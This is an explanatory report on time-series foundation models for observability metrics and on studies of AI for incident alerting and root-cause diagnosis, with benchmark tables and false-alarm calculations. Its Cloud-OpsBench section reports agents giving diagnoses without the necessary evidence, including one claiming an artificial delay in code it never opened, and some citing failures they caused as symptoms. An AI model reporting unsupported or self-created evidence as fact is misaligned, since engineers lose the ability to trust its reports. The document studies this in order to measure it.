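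General models can make up some of the difference by learning from a series' own past. Choudhry and colleagues run a model on several altered versions of the history, such as one without the oldest readings or one with only the changes between readings. They test each version on earlier stretches with known outcomes, then average the forecast from the unaltered history with forecasts from up to three versions that did better than it in those tests.

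On BOOM, this reduced the error of the three general models by 3.5–5.9% and Toto's by only 1.7%. Toto still led TiRex-2 by 7%, down from 9%. The method also took 2.3–9.5 times as much computation as a single forecast on GIFT-Eval, which is a lot for anyone with a million metrics.

Training on monitoring data may also make a model worse at forecasting series that barely change. Cohen and colleagues tested models separately on nearly constant series, and Toto 1.0 had a CRPS of 0.025, worse than the best Moirai model's 0.003. On some of these series, Toto's forecast ranges were too wide, perhaps because its training data contain many large anomalies. If the shop's error count is nearly always zero, a range that is too wide would cause fewer false alarms, but it might also hide a small rise in errors.

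### What Toto learned about metrics

In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) looked for knowledge of metrics inside Toto 1.0. They trained linear probes to predict facts about BOOM's series from the model's internal state. For comparison, they trained other models from scratch to predict the same facts directly from the readings.

The probes were better than the best comparison model at telling whether a metric had short or medium intervals between readings (macro F1 of 0.77 vs. 0.63) and slightly better at telling gauges, rates and distributions apart (0.55 vs. 0.50). They were no better at telling whether a metric came from an application, a database or the underlying infrastructure.

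Toto thus represents some properties of metrics that are hard to learn from a few hundred series. But MOMENT, a general time-series model, also represented all three facts better than an untrained copy did, so a model may not need specialised training to learn them.

A model can also represent a fact without using it. Mavani and colleagues took Toto's internal state for a calm series and blended in its state for a series about to have a burst of extreme values. The probe then predicted a burst, but Toto's forecasts were no burstier than when the researchers blended in the state for a randomly chosen series.

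### Another company's metrics

Toto's training data and BOOM both come from Datadog's own systems. The training data come from production, the systems that serve customers, and BOOM comes from staging, where engineers try out software before release. Datadog's platform keeps the two apart, so Cohen and colleagues are certain that no test data leaked into training. Mavani and colleagues, who don't work at Datadog, describe the overlap as unknown.

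Even with no leak, the two sources are closely related. If the shop tested new releases on spare servers, the metrics from those servers would resemble the metrics from its live servers, because both run the same software. Toto could therefore do well on BOOM by learning how Datadog's services behave and still have no advantage at the shop.

The best available check comes from Cisco, which owns the monitoring company Splunk. *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report* (Gou, Khare and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster that takes in each metric at two resolutions. For one-minute data, it uses the last 512 readings, or about eight and a half hours, and the last 512 hourly averages, or about three weeks. At the shop, this would give the model both the last few minutes of latency and the weekly cycle. A model that used only one-minute readings would need 30,720 of them to cover the same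 three weeks. The format also suits the data companies have, because monitoring systems often delete detailed readings after a while but keep hourly averages.

Gou and colleagues continued training TimesFM 2.0, a general time-series model, on more than 300 billion readings. Of these, 51.5% came from Splunk's monitoring of its own systems, 34% from public collections and 14.5% from artificial series.

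Gou and colleagues found that the choice of training metrics affected the model's forecasts. Some metrics are running totals, such as the number of requests served since a program started, and can only rise. With too many of these in the training data, the model tended to continue every series as a straight line. They therefore converted the totals into changes between readings.

Gou and colleagues tested several models on metrics from Splunk. None of these series were in the training data, and all the readings were more recent than those used for training. The table shows each model's MASE relative to a forecast that repeats the last value. The column headings give the number of detailed readings that the other models received, while Cisco's model always received 512 readings at each resolution. The test data differed between the two input lengths, so figures are comparable only within a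 column.

| Model | 1-minute data, 512 readings | 1-minute data, 1,024 readings | 5-minute data, 512 readings | 5-minute data, 1,024 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's model | 0.457 | 0.526 | 0.544 | 0.584 |
| Toto 1.0 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.706 | 0.605 | 0.626 | 0.625 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.729 | 0.616 | 0.671 | 0.634 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 0.672 | 0.721 | 0.779 | 0.745 |
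| Chronos-Bolt | 0.808 | 0.772 | 0.740 | 0.761 |

Toto 1.0 had a lower error in seven of eight comparisons with TimesFM-2.0 and Chronos-Bolt, the versions available when Datadog released it. This is evidence that some of what it learned from Datadog's data applies to other companies. It was about level with the newer Chronos-2, slightly better on one-minute data and slightly worse on five-minute data. On BOOM, which consists of Datadog's own metrics, Toto 1.0's MASE was 4% lower than Chronos-2's, so its small advantage over the best general model of late 2025 mostly disappeared on another company's metrics.

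The comparison isn't entirely fair to Toto, which was trained on histories of 4,096 readings but received at most 1,024 here. Toto 2.0 has a much larger lead on BOOM, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on metrics from outside Datadog.

### What Cisco's extra training achieved

Cisco's model had by far the lowest error, but both the test metrics and much of its training data came from Splunk. The most useful comparison is with TimesFM-2.0, the model it started as. Continued training reduced the MASE on Splunk's metrics by 22–32%. On GIFT-Eval, excluding the datasets TimesFM-2.0 had trained on, the MASE hardly changed overall and fell by only 3% where at least 512 readings of history were available.

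Both the training data and the input format changed, so the improvement can't be credited to monitoring data alone. The format probably doesn't explain all of it, because Cisco's model gained little on GIFT-Eval, where it also received both resolutions. But hourly averages might help more with metrics than with other data, and Gou and colleagues didn't train a version on public data alone.

Cisco also cleaned the data in a way that favours its model. It removed stretches with long flat spots or few distinct values, which it regards as records of events and not true time series. It also removed sudden changes of level after a steady history, because no model could predict them, and kept fewer of the most irregular stretches. The test data went through similar filters, so the shop's jump from 150 to 210 milliseconds after a faulty release would probably be missing from it. Datadog considers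 flat and irregular series typical of monitoring data, so the two companies don't fully agree on what a monitoring model should be able to forecast.

Smaller training runs suggest that adapting a general model needn't take an enormous amount of data. Training on 10 billion readings in the same proportions lowered the MASE on one-minute data from 0.672 to 0.499, about 80% of the improvement from the full 300 billion. Gou and colleagues also found that continuing to train TimesFM was faster than starting from scratch. A company with its own monitoring data could therefore specialise a general model instead of building a new one.

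### Newer general models

TimesFM-3 and then Timestral overtook Toto 2.0 on the general benchmarks in the second half of 2026, although neither was built for monitoring. Neither seems to have a published BOOM score, and neither is on the BOOM leaderboard that Choudhry and colleagues reproduced in November 2026. On that leaderboard, the largest Toto 2.0 has a MASE of 0.581, compared with 0.632 for TimesFM-2.5 and 0.641 for Chronos-2.

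TimesFM-3's improvement over TimesFM-2.5 on other data gives a rough idea of how it would perform on BOOM. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides GIFT-Eval's short-horizon results by eight structural features of the series. TimesFM-3's error was 2–9% lower than TimesFM-2.5's, depending on the feature. The same improvement on BOOM would give TimesFM-3 a MASE between 0.575, which would match the largest Toto 2.0, and 0.617, which would still be well behind it.

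A general model's BOOM score would help settle whether monitoring needs a specialised model. If the general model matched Toto on Datadog's own metrics, specialised training would be a convenience at most. Until someone publishes such a score, the shop's engineers can run the candidates on their own metrics from last month and compare the errors. Toto 2.0's weights are free for commercial use, so trying it costs little.

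### An experiment to isolate the value of monitoring data

To measure what monitoring data contribute, researchers would have to change the data and keep everything else the same. They could train three copies of one model on the same number of readings, for the same number of steps, and include the same artificial series in each copy's training data. The rest of the data would come from Datadog for one copy, Splunk for another, and public collections for the third. The best training settings may depend on the data, so researchers should tune them separately for each copy, with the same budget.

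The researchers would then test every copy on BOOM, on Splunk's metrics and on metrics from a third company that supplied no training data. If the copy trained on Datadog's metrics and the copy trained on Splunk's both beat the public-data copy on the third company's metrics, monitoring data would be valuable in general. If each did better only on metrics from the company that supplied its training data, the advantage would come from training on that company's particular systems. Every company would then need to adapt a model to its own metrics, and a shared monitoring model would be of little use.

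Public datasets contain few series recorded every ten seconds, so the copy trained on them might do badly only because it had little training data at that interval. A fourth copy, trained on similarly frequent readings from other sources such as factory sensors, would show whether the cause is the sampling interval or the subject matter.

Datadog could answer part of the question with little compute by scoring the 10-million-parameter models from Khwaja and colleagues' search on BOOM as well as GIFT-Eval. Each model took a few hours to train, and they differed in how much monitoring data they were trained on. The scores would therefore show how the error on Datadog's metrics changes with the share of monitoring data, but not how it changes on other companies' metrics.

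### Metrics as a distinct kind of data

Khwaja and colleagues at Datadog think even Toto 2.0 isn't specialised enough. In their announcement of the model, they call metrics "a distinct data modality with unique properties" and write that treating them as ordinary time series loses information.

One example is a metric that records a whole distribution. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests in ten seconds, of which 995 take 150 milliseconds and five get stuck for 30 seconds. The average is 299 milliseconds, the same as if every request had taken that long. An engineer would respond very differently to these two situations, which a model could tell apart from the full distribution but not from the average alone.

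Other properties of monitoring data fit poorly into Toto's input. Related metrics may have different sampling intervals, and cycles may be uneven or overlap. A system can also have far more variates than a model can read at once, so the relevant ones must be selected first. Toto also has no information about what a series measures, because Cohen and colleagues removed the names and labels from its training data and kept only the numbers.

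In the long term, Datadog plans to build a model that also uses logs, traces, code changes and the connections between services. This is a stronger argument for specialised models than Toto's lead on BOOM, because a forecaster that accepts only series of numbers can't use such information, however much it is trained. The argument is untested, and BOOM can't test it because it reduces every metric to a plain series of numbers, which Datadog considers inadequate.

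## How far can people rely on AI monitoring?

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages of an incident in a computer system. Monitoring software or customers notice unusual behaviour, engineers judge how serious it is, and a team finds the cause and then repairs the system. Most of the evidence about AI concerns two jobs within this sequence, alerting and diagnosis. In alerting, a model has to judge all the data continuously, and nearly all of it is normal. Diagnosis begins when people already know that something has broken and roughly when. General models have done badly in tests of alerting and much better in tests of diagnosis. These findings concern numerical telemetry and the accompanying logs and traces, and they don't show how well AI monitors judge what another AI writes.

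### Alerting on a mobile network

Feng, Varvarigos and colleagues (2026), in *TelecomTS*, tested alerting on data from a 5G network in their laboratory. A mobile device streamed video and downloaded files while the team recorded 18 measurements ten times a second, including signal quality and the number of bytes sent. They caused real anomalies by jamming the device's signal and created artificial ones by altering the recordings to imitate ten kinds of fault described in the telecommunications literature.

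Each sample covered 12.8 seconds, and 20% of the test samples contained an anomaly. The general models, all from 2025, had to determine from the readings whether a sample contained an anomaly. In a second round, the prompt also included a warning that such data naturally go up and down.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1, with the warning | 17.3% | 60.9% | 27.0% |
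| o4-mini | 18.8% | 100% | 31.6% |
| o4-mini, with the warning | 24.6% | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.9% | 60.0% | 36.2% |
| Toto | 52.1% | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| Mantis, without scale | 58.5% | 85.0% | 69.2% |
| Mantis | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Always raising the alarm | 20.0% | 100% | 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini caught every anomaly because they raised the alarm on practically every sample. Feng and colleagues call this "flagging everything" in the slides for their talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The warning made both models raise fewer alarms but didn't make them much better at recognising faults. GPT-4.1's precision fell below the 20% it would have got by raising alarms at random.

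Sudden bursts of traffic are normal on this network. For example, the number of bytes sent jumps when somebody starts a video. Every model in the study raised a false alarm on one sample of this kind. A real fault may appear as a less dramatic change, such as a lasting shift in level.

Mantis, a model for classifying series, did best in the table because it keeps track of absolute scale. Many numerical models rescale their input, which can hide a fault. If the shop's latency has been stuck at 400 milliseconds since before a sample begins, the scaled readings are small movements around zero, as they would be at a healthy 150. Mantis receives the original average and spread of each patch along with the scaled readings. When Feng and colleagues gave the same kind of information to five other networks, the networks' F1 scores rose from 32–48% to 71–85%.

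The comparison gives the numerical models an advantage, because each had at least a final layer trained on labelled examples from this network, while the language models were given none. Newer language models may do better. But good results on questions about incidents can't make up for the missing evidence on alerting. GPT-5 came close to human experts on ARFBench, for example, although the benchmark's questions were about series that engineers were already discussing.

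### False alarms when faults are rare

Faults are much rarer in a working system than in this test, and precision falls as they become rarer, even if the detector is just as good. Let p be the share of checks that fall during a real fault, r the detector's recall, and f its false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal checks that set off an alarm. Then

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the shop checks its latency every ten seconds. It makes 10,000 checks in about 28 hours, and 10 of them contain a real fault. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 9.5 of the 10 on average. It also raises about 100 false alarms on the other 9,990 checks, so only about 9% of its alarms are real (its precision). The engineers get a false alarm about every 17 minutes from a single metric.

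Better recall would hardly help, because even with 100% recall, only about 9% of alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten to be real.

The same calculation applies to Mantis. With 80% precision and recall on 1,000 samples, 200 of them anomalous, it finds 160 anomalies and raises 40 false alarms on the 800 normal samples, a false-alarm rate of 5%. At the shop's fault rate, it would catch 8 faults in 10,000 checks and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

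Engineers can reduce false alarms by sending an alert only when a problem lasts for several checks. Requiring three detections in a row would cut a false alarm rate of one in a hundred to one in a million if false alarms were independent, but they aren't, because a sale or a backup that triggers one usually lasts long enough to trigger the next. Waiting also delays the response to real faults.

Frequent false alarms affect how people respond to real ones. Splunk's *State of Observability 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,855 IT and engineering professionals. 52% named the volume of false alerts as a source of stress, and 43% said they spent more time than they should responding to alerts. Only 13% said they often or always ignored or suppressed alerts, but 73% had experienced outages because somebody had done so.

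Splunk sells monitoring software, and its survey can't show how behaviour changes as precision falls. The survey is still a good reason to treat false alarms as a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because even a detector with 95% recall doesn't help if the engineers have muted it.

### Diagnosing a known incident

In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (October 2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues compared methods of root-cause analysis on 90 incidents from eight public datasets. Testers had deliberately caused the faults in systems that included online shops, a bank and a telecommunications network. Each method received the period of the incident, an earlier period for comparison, the telemetry from both periods and a list of components, and had to rank the components most likely to be the cause.

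Researchers have hand-built many language-model agents for this job, with programs that fix part of the investigation in advance, for example through a set procedure for each type of fault or a vote among agents with different roles. Bi and colleagues compared five of these agents with three much simpler setups. In the first, the model received a package of evidence and answered in a single call. In the second, it wrote its own database queries. The third used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which wrote and ran its own analysis programs.

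The table shows how often each method ranked a correct cause first. The language-model results are averages over up to three mid-priced models from 2026: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

| Method | Correct cause ranked first |
|---|---|
| Codex | 77.2% |
| Model with database queries | 72.8% |
| Single call | 65.3% |
| Best hand-built agent (FoA) | 53.3% |
| Weakest hand-built agent (mABC) | 15.6% |
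| Best method without a language model (NSigma) | 38.9% |
| Random ranking | 5.5% |

Codex averaged 87.0% accuracy with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. The same model using database queries was almost as accurate and took about 45 seconds per incident.

One incident shows how fixed steps can go wrong. In an online shop, a configuration fault stopped requests from reaching the inventory service. That service recorded no errors, but the shopping-cart service that depended on it began to fail. The cart's log contained "Connection refused" with the inventory service's address 43 times before the fault and 609 times during it. With GPT-6 Luna, all three simple setups found this message and blamed the inventory service.

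FoA selected a general procedure that doesn't read the logs, and it identified the cart as the cause. mABC followed the chain of failing calls and also stopped at the cart, because it had no failing calls to inspect further down. NSigma looks for metrics that have risen unusually far, so it ranked the inventory service's request count, which had fallen sharply, 372nd out of 373.

Bi and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether removing the fixed steps improved any agent. Three months earlier, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) had done an experiment of this kind with GPT-5.2 in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*. They used OpenRCA, a benchmark where the telemetry for one 30-minute window takes up about 2 gigabytes. The model has to name the faulty component, the type of fault, the time the fault began (to within 60 seconds), or some combination of these. A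 case counts as solved only if every requested item is right.

The benchmark's own agent solved 11–29% of cases, depending on the dataset. Gopal and Krishnan built a different system, in which scripts pick out the readings that cross a threshold and the model then reasons about them. On one deployment of an online market, this system solved 11 of 78 cases when the prompt prescribed a five-step procedure and 22 when it didn't.

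An instruction to favour the earliest anomaly seems to have caused much of the loss in accuracy. Readings at the start of a window may still be abnormal because of the previous fault, and the model often placed the start of the new fault there. Removing only this instruction raised the number of solved cases to 19 and cut the median error in the start time from 700 seconds to 34. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the gain from dropping the whole procedure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the trial without this instruction was run only once.

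Specific knowledge about faults had a clearer effect. Gopal and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 the correct causes of incidents on another deployment of the same market and had it work out which evidence pointed to them. The model then used these analyses to write rules for telling faults apart. With the rules, the system solved 28 of the 78 cases instead of 11, a significant difference. With the rules and no fixed procedure, it solved 33.

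Success rates were 65–87% in one study and 11–42% in the other, mostly because the tests differed. Bi and colleagues took 14 of their incidents from OpenRCA, and Codex named the right component in these 65.5% of the time. They didn't ask for the fault's type or start time, and they used newer models. They also screened 542 incidents and rejected 194, many because the telemetry contained no evidence of the fault or because the period before it wasn't normal. Engineers on call can't reject such incidents, so accuracy in practice is likely to be lower.

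### Diagnosis without reading curves

The models in the telecom study also had to identify which of 11 kinds of fault had caused a known anomaly. They were right 12–25% of the time from the readings alone, and 23–28% of the time when given hints about which measurements each fault affects. The models in later studies did better partly because they were newer, but they were also given much better information.

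The task is far easier when the model is given the time of the incident. The model then doesn't have to find a rare fault among thousands of normal checks, and it can compare the incident with an ordinary period. In Bi and colleagues' study, this let a model simply count errors before and during the fault.

Logs and traces also put much of the evidence into words. For example, a message that a connection to the inventory service was refused identifies the service, which a curve of the cart's error rate doesn't. In 33 incidents involving errors, outages, configuration faults or broken network connections, Bi and colleagues found that NSigma, which uses only metrics, identified the cause 15% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-6 Luna using Codex or database queries. In 34 incidents where a resource such as memory ran short, NSigma identified the cause 62% of the time, compared with 65% for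 a single call to GPT-6 Luna. General models therefore had the largest advantage over NSigma where the evidence was in text and records of calls.

Language models can also handle metrics well if they calculate instead of looking at the data. Ten of the incidents had no logs or traces, and the model that could query a database got 95.6% of those right, compared with 80% for NSigma. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier finding that code helps models with questions that need a calculation.

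In other setups, scripts do the calculations before the model receives any input. The evidence package for a single call includes a metric only if its change during the incident scores at least 4. The score is the shift in the median or 60% of the largest single departure, whichever is greater, measured in units of the metric's usual spread.

A filter like this simplifies the model's task but can discard the relevant metric. Suppose the shop's latency is usually 150 milliseconds, with a spread of 20. A faulty release that raises it to 210 shifts the median by only 3 spreads. The script would leave latency out of the package unless at least one reading went above about 283 milliseconds, and nothing in the model's input would show what was missing.

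Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) left even less to the model in *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*. A program collects the system's state, summarises signs of failure for each component and prepares numbered pieces of evidence. Jev, a fast, cheap model, then chooses from the options it is given. GPT-6 Astra marked the answers and passed 80 of 105 diagnoses. The median time was 14.6 seconds.

In one test, a service kept running out of memory. The program detected that the service's memory limit was 16 mebibytes, although its template specified 256, and found the rule that could have changed the limit. Jev identified this as the key evidence, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that the program had already done a substantial part of the diagnosis.

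Such methods work less well when a fault leaves neither an error message nor an obvious outlier. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 754 incidents recorded on two test systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service. Agents investigate the incidents with 12 diagnostic tools, and they receive metrics only as alerts from threshold-based detectors. GPT-5 named both the right component and the right type of fault in 68% of cases on each system.

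The hardest faults in the train-ticket service were performance faults, such as overloaded processors and slow or unreliable network connections. GPT-5 got none of them right, and the best of 11 models got 29% right. Each of the service's 41 components can appear healthy while delays spread among them. An engineer would want to compare when each component slowed down and by how much, so reading curves better would probably help most with these faults.

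Gopal and Krishnan checked 70 cases and found that the faulty component had readings beyond a threshold in 69 of them. Many other components did too, so the model still had to work out which one was the cause.

### Right answers with missing evidence

Wang and colleagues also recorded which facts an investigator would need to establish each cause, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion. GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of cases on the online shop and 29.4% on the train-ticket service. These cases made up nearly half of its correct diagnoses.

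The team examined 100 such investigations by three models to check whether the agents had established the cause in valid ways that the team hadn't listed. In 73%, the agent had stopped at an error message without tracing it to its source. In another 22%, the agent had guessed when the evidence was consistent with several causes. The agent had established the cause in an unlisted way in only 5%.

In one case, the latency of the shop's product catalogue rose from about 2 milliseconds to about 4,000. The agent reported that the program contained an artificial delay, but it never opened the program to check. The code did contain a three-second pause, but the latency alone couldn't prove it, since an overloaded processor can also slow a service down.

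An engineer who receives a diagnosis doesn't yet know whether it is right, so the evidence behind it matters, even though a diagnosis can be right without it and experienced engineers also act on hunches. The table uses the published figures to show how often GPT-5's diagnosis was correct when it had collected all the necessary evidence and when it hadn't.

| System | Correct with complete evidence | Correct with incomplete evidence |
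|---|---|---|
| Online shop | about 90% | about 54% |
| Train-ticket service | about 96% | about 49% |

GPT-5's unsupported answers were therefore right about half the time, far more often than random choices among all the components and faults would be. Less capable models were less reliable even when they had complete evidence. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, was then right only about 61% of the time on the online shop.

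The software around a model affects how thoroughly it investigates. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1, an open model, on the train-ticket service in several setups. In a basic loop of reasoning and tool use, it collected complete evidence in 38% of cases and named the right cause in 55%. With Codex, these figures rose to 81% and 67%, using about 60% more tokens. Evidence collection improved much more than accuracy, which suggests that developers who check only final answers would miss most of the improvement.

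Agents can also create misleading evidence. Some tested a connection on the wrong port and then treated the resulting failure as a symptom of the incident. An engineer who reads only the agent's summary would have no reason to doubt this evidence, because the connection did fail.

Repeating a diagnosis can expose some weak answers. In three runs with GPT-6 Luna, Codex correctly diagnosed 62%, 69% and 76% of Bi and colleagues' incidents, and it solved about a third of the incidents in some runs but not others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that share was only 7–8%. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that an answer is right. Su and colleagues tested Jev five times on each of 21 faults, and it passed every time on 16 faults and failed every time on the other five.

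### Experience in practice

An engineer who uses these systems describes similar strengths and weaknesses. Alex Palcuie works on keeping Anthropic's services running and previously spent eight years doing the same for Google's cloud, according to *Claude can't save itself* (2026), a report on a talk Palcuie gave in London in March 2026. In the published outline of the talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Palcuie calls AI superhuman at observing logs and traces but says it struggles to distinguish causation from correlation.

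A summary of the talk, daily.dev's *Fixing Claude with Claude*, gives an example of each. Claude detected a case of fraud that people would have missed. In another incident, it blamed a lack of capacity when the real problem was a broken KV cache, which stores a language model's intermediate results so the model doesn't have to recalculate them. Servers that lose these results have more work to do, so they can look as if they have too many requests. Adding servers would reduce the load on each one without fixing the cache.

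Palcuie also found that Claude wrote reports on past incidents that read well but missed deeper causes, and that Claude didn't know a system's history. This is one engineer's experience, and the newest models in the studies came out later. But the criticism is more credible coming from an Anthropic engineer, since the company has an interest in promoting Claude.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an evening when an engineer learned that about 44 automatic tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody turned on a software setting that morning. This was a favourable case for a language model, because the change was recorded with a definite time and nobody needed to interpret a noisy curve.

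Many organisations already use AI agents for diagnosis. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an October 2026 Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. It found that 62% frequently relied on AI agents to work out why systems had failed, while 56% had no way to measure the quality of the agents' output. About 85% thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it.

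In Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026), 86% of respondents said agents had helped them detect problems faster. Pogorelec reports that 14% said recovery had become slower. One possible reason is the time engineers spend checking an agent's reasoning before they trust it, which some call a "verification tax". Splunk sells tools for monitoring AI agents, so it benefits from both enthusiasm about agents and worry about their mistakes. The answers are also respondents' own impressions, and many respondents had no quality measurements to base them on.

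### What would justify relying on AI for alerts

Before relying on a new detector, the shop should run it on live data for some weeks without sending its alarms to anyone. This tests the detector at the real fault rate, which a benchmark with 20% anomalies can't do. The engineers can then count how many alarms they would have received each day and how many were real. The trial should include sales, backups and new releases, when unusual readings are often harmless.

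A detector that hardly ever raises an alarm can still have high precision, so the shop also needs to count the incidents the detector misses. The shop can look for these in customer complaints, its existing alarms and its records of past outages, since the new detector's alarms won't include them.

It takes many incidents to establish high recall. A detector with a true recall of 95% has a 4.8% chance of catching 59 incidents in a row (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048), so catching 59 out of 59 would be reasonable evidence that recall is above 95%. If the shop has two incidents a month, collecting that many takes almost two and a half years. Replaying old incidents and deliberately causing harmless faults would speed this up, though deliberate faults may be easier to detect than unexpected ones.

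Using a general model to watch a million metrics is also expensive. It is more practical to have a cheap numerical detector raise alarms and a language model review them. Suppose the language model dismisses 90% of false alarms and keeps 90% of real ones. In the earlier example, the 100 false alarms fall to 10 and precision rises from 9% to 46%, but the share of faults that reach an engineer falls from 95% to 85.5%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault would do, and engineers would also need to test the language model's error rates.

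The shop should keep some conventional alarms in any case, such as one that goes off when customers' error rate stays above a fixed limit for five minutes. A simple rule like this keeps working when an AI provider has an outage, and it can catch faults that the new detector missed. It limits the damage from a bad detector, but it won't catch everything, so the detector's recall still matters.

### What would justify relying on AI for diagnosis

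For diagnosis, the most useful test is a set of the organisation's own past incidents with known causes. It should include slow performance problems that left no error message, incidents with more than one fault, and some where the telemetry doesn't show the cause. In that last group, a good agent would report that it can't identify the cause. The agent shouldn't be given information that engineers discovered only later, such as the exact time the fault began.

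The evidence behind an agent's answer should be scored separately from the answer itself. GPT-5's results in Cloud-OpsBench suggest that this evidence helps engineers a great deal in judging whether to believe the answer. In a live incident nobody has a list of the necessary facts, so engineers have to work out what would directly show the suspected mechanism. For example, someone should look at the code if the agent attributes the problem to a delay there, or check whether the number of requests has risen if it attributes the problem to a lack of capacity. Where it is safe, engineers can also undo the suspected change and see whether latency recovers.

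These checks take time, which an organisation should count when it measures whether agents speed up recovery. They also require people who can still investigate a fault themselves. Palcuie warns that relying too heavily on AI may weaken that ability, so engineers would need to keep diagnosing some incidents without it.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how the AI's output is used. A wrong suggestion about where to look wastes a few minutes, and Pogorelec notes that a bad alert threshold takes about a minute to reverse. An agent that can restart databases or change production code based on its own diagnosis can do far more harm, and the published accuracy figures don't justify letting it do this unchecked.
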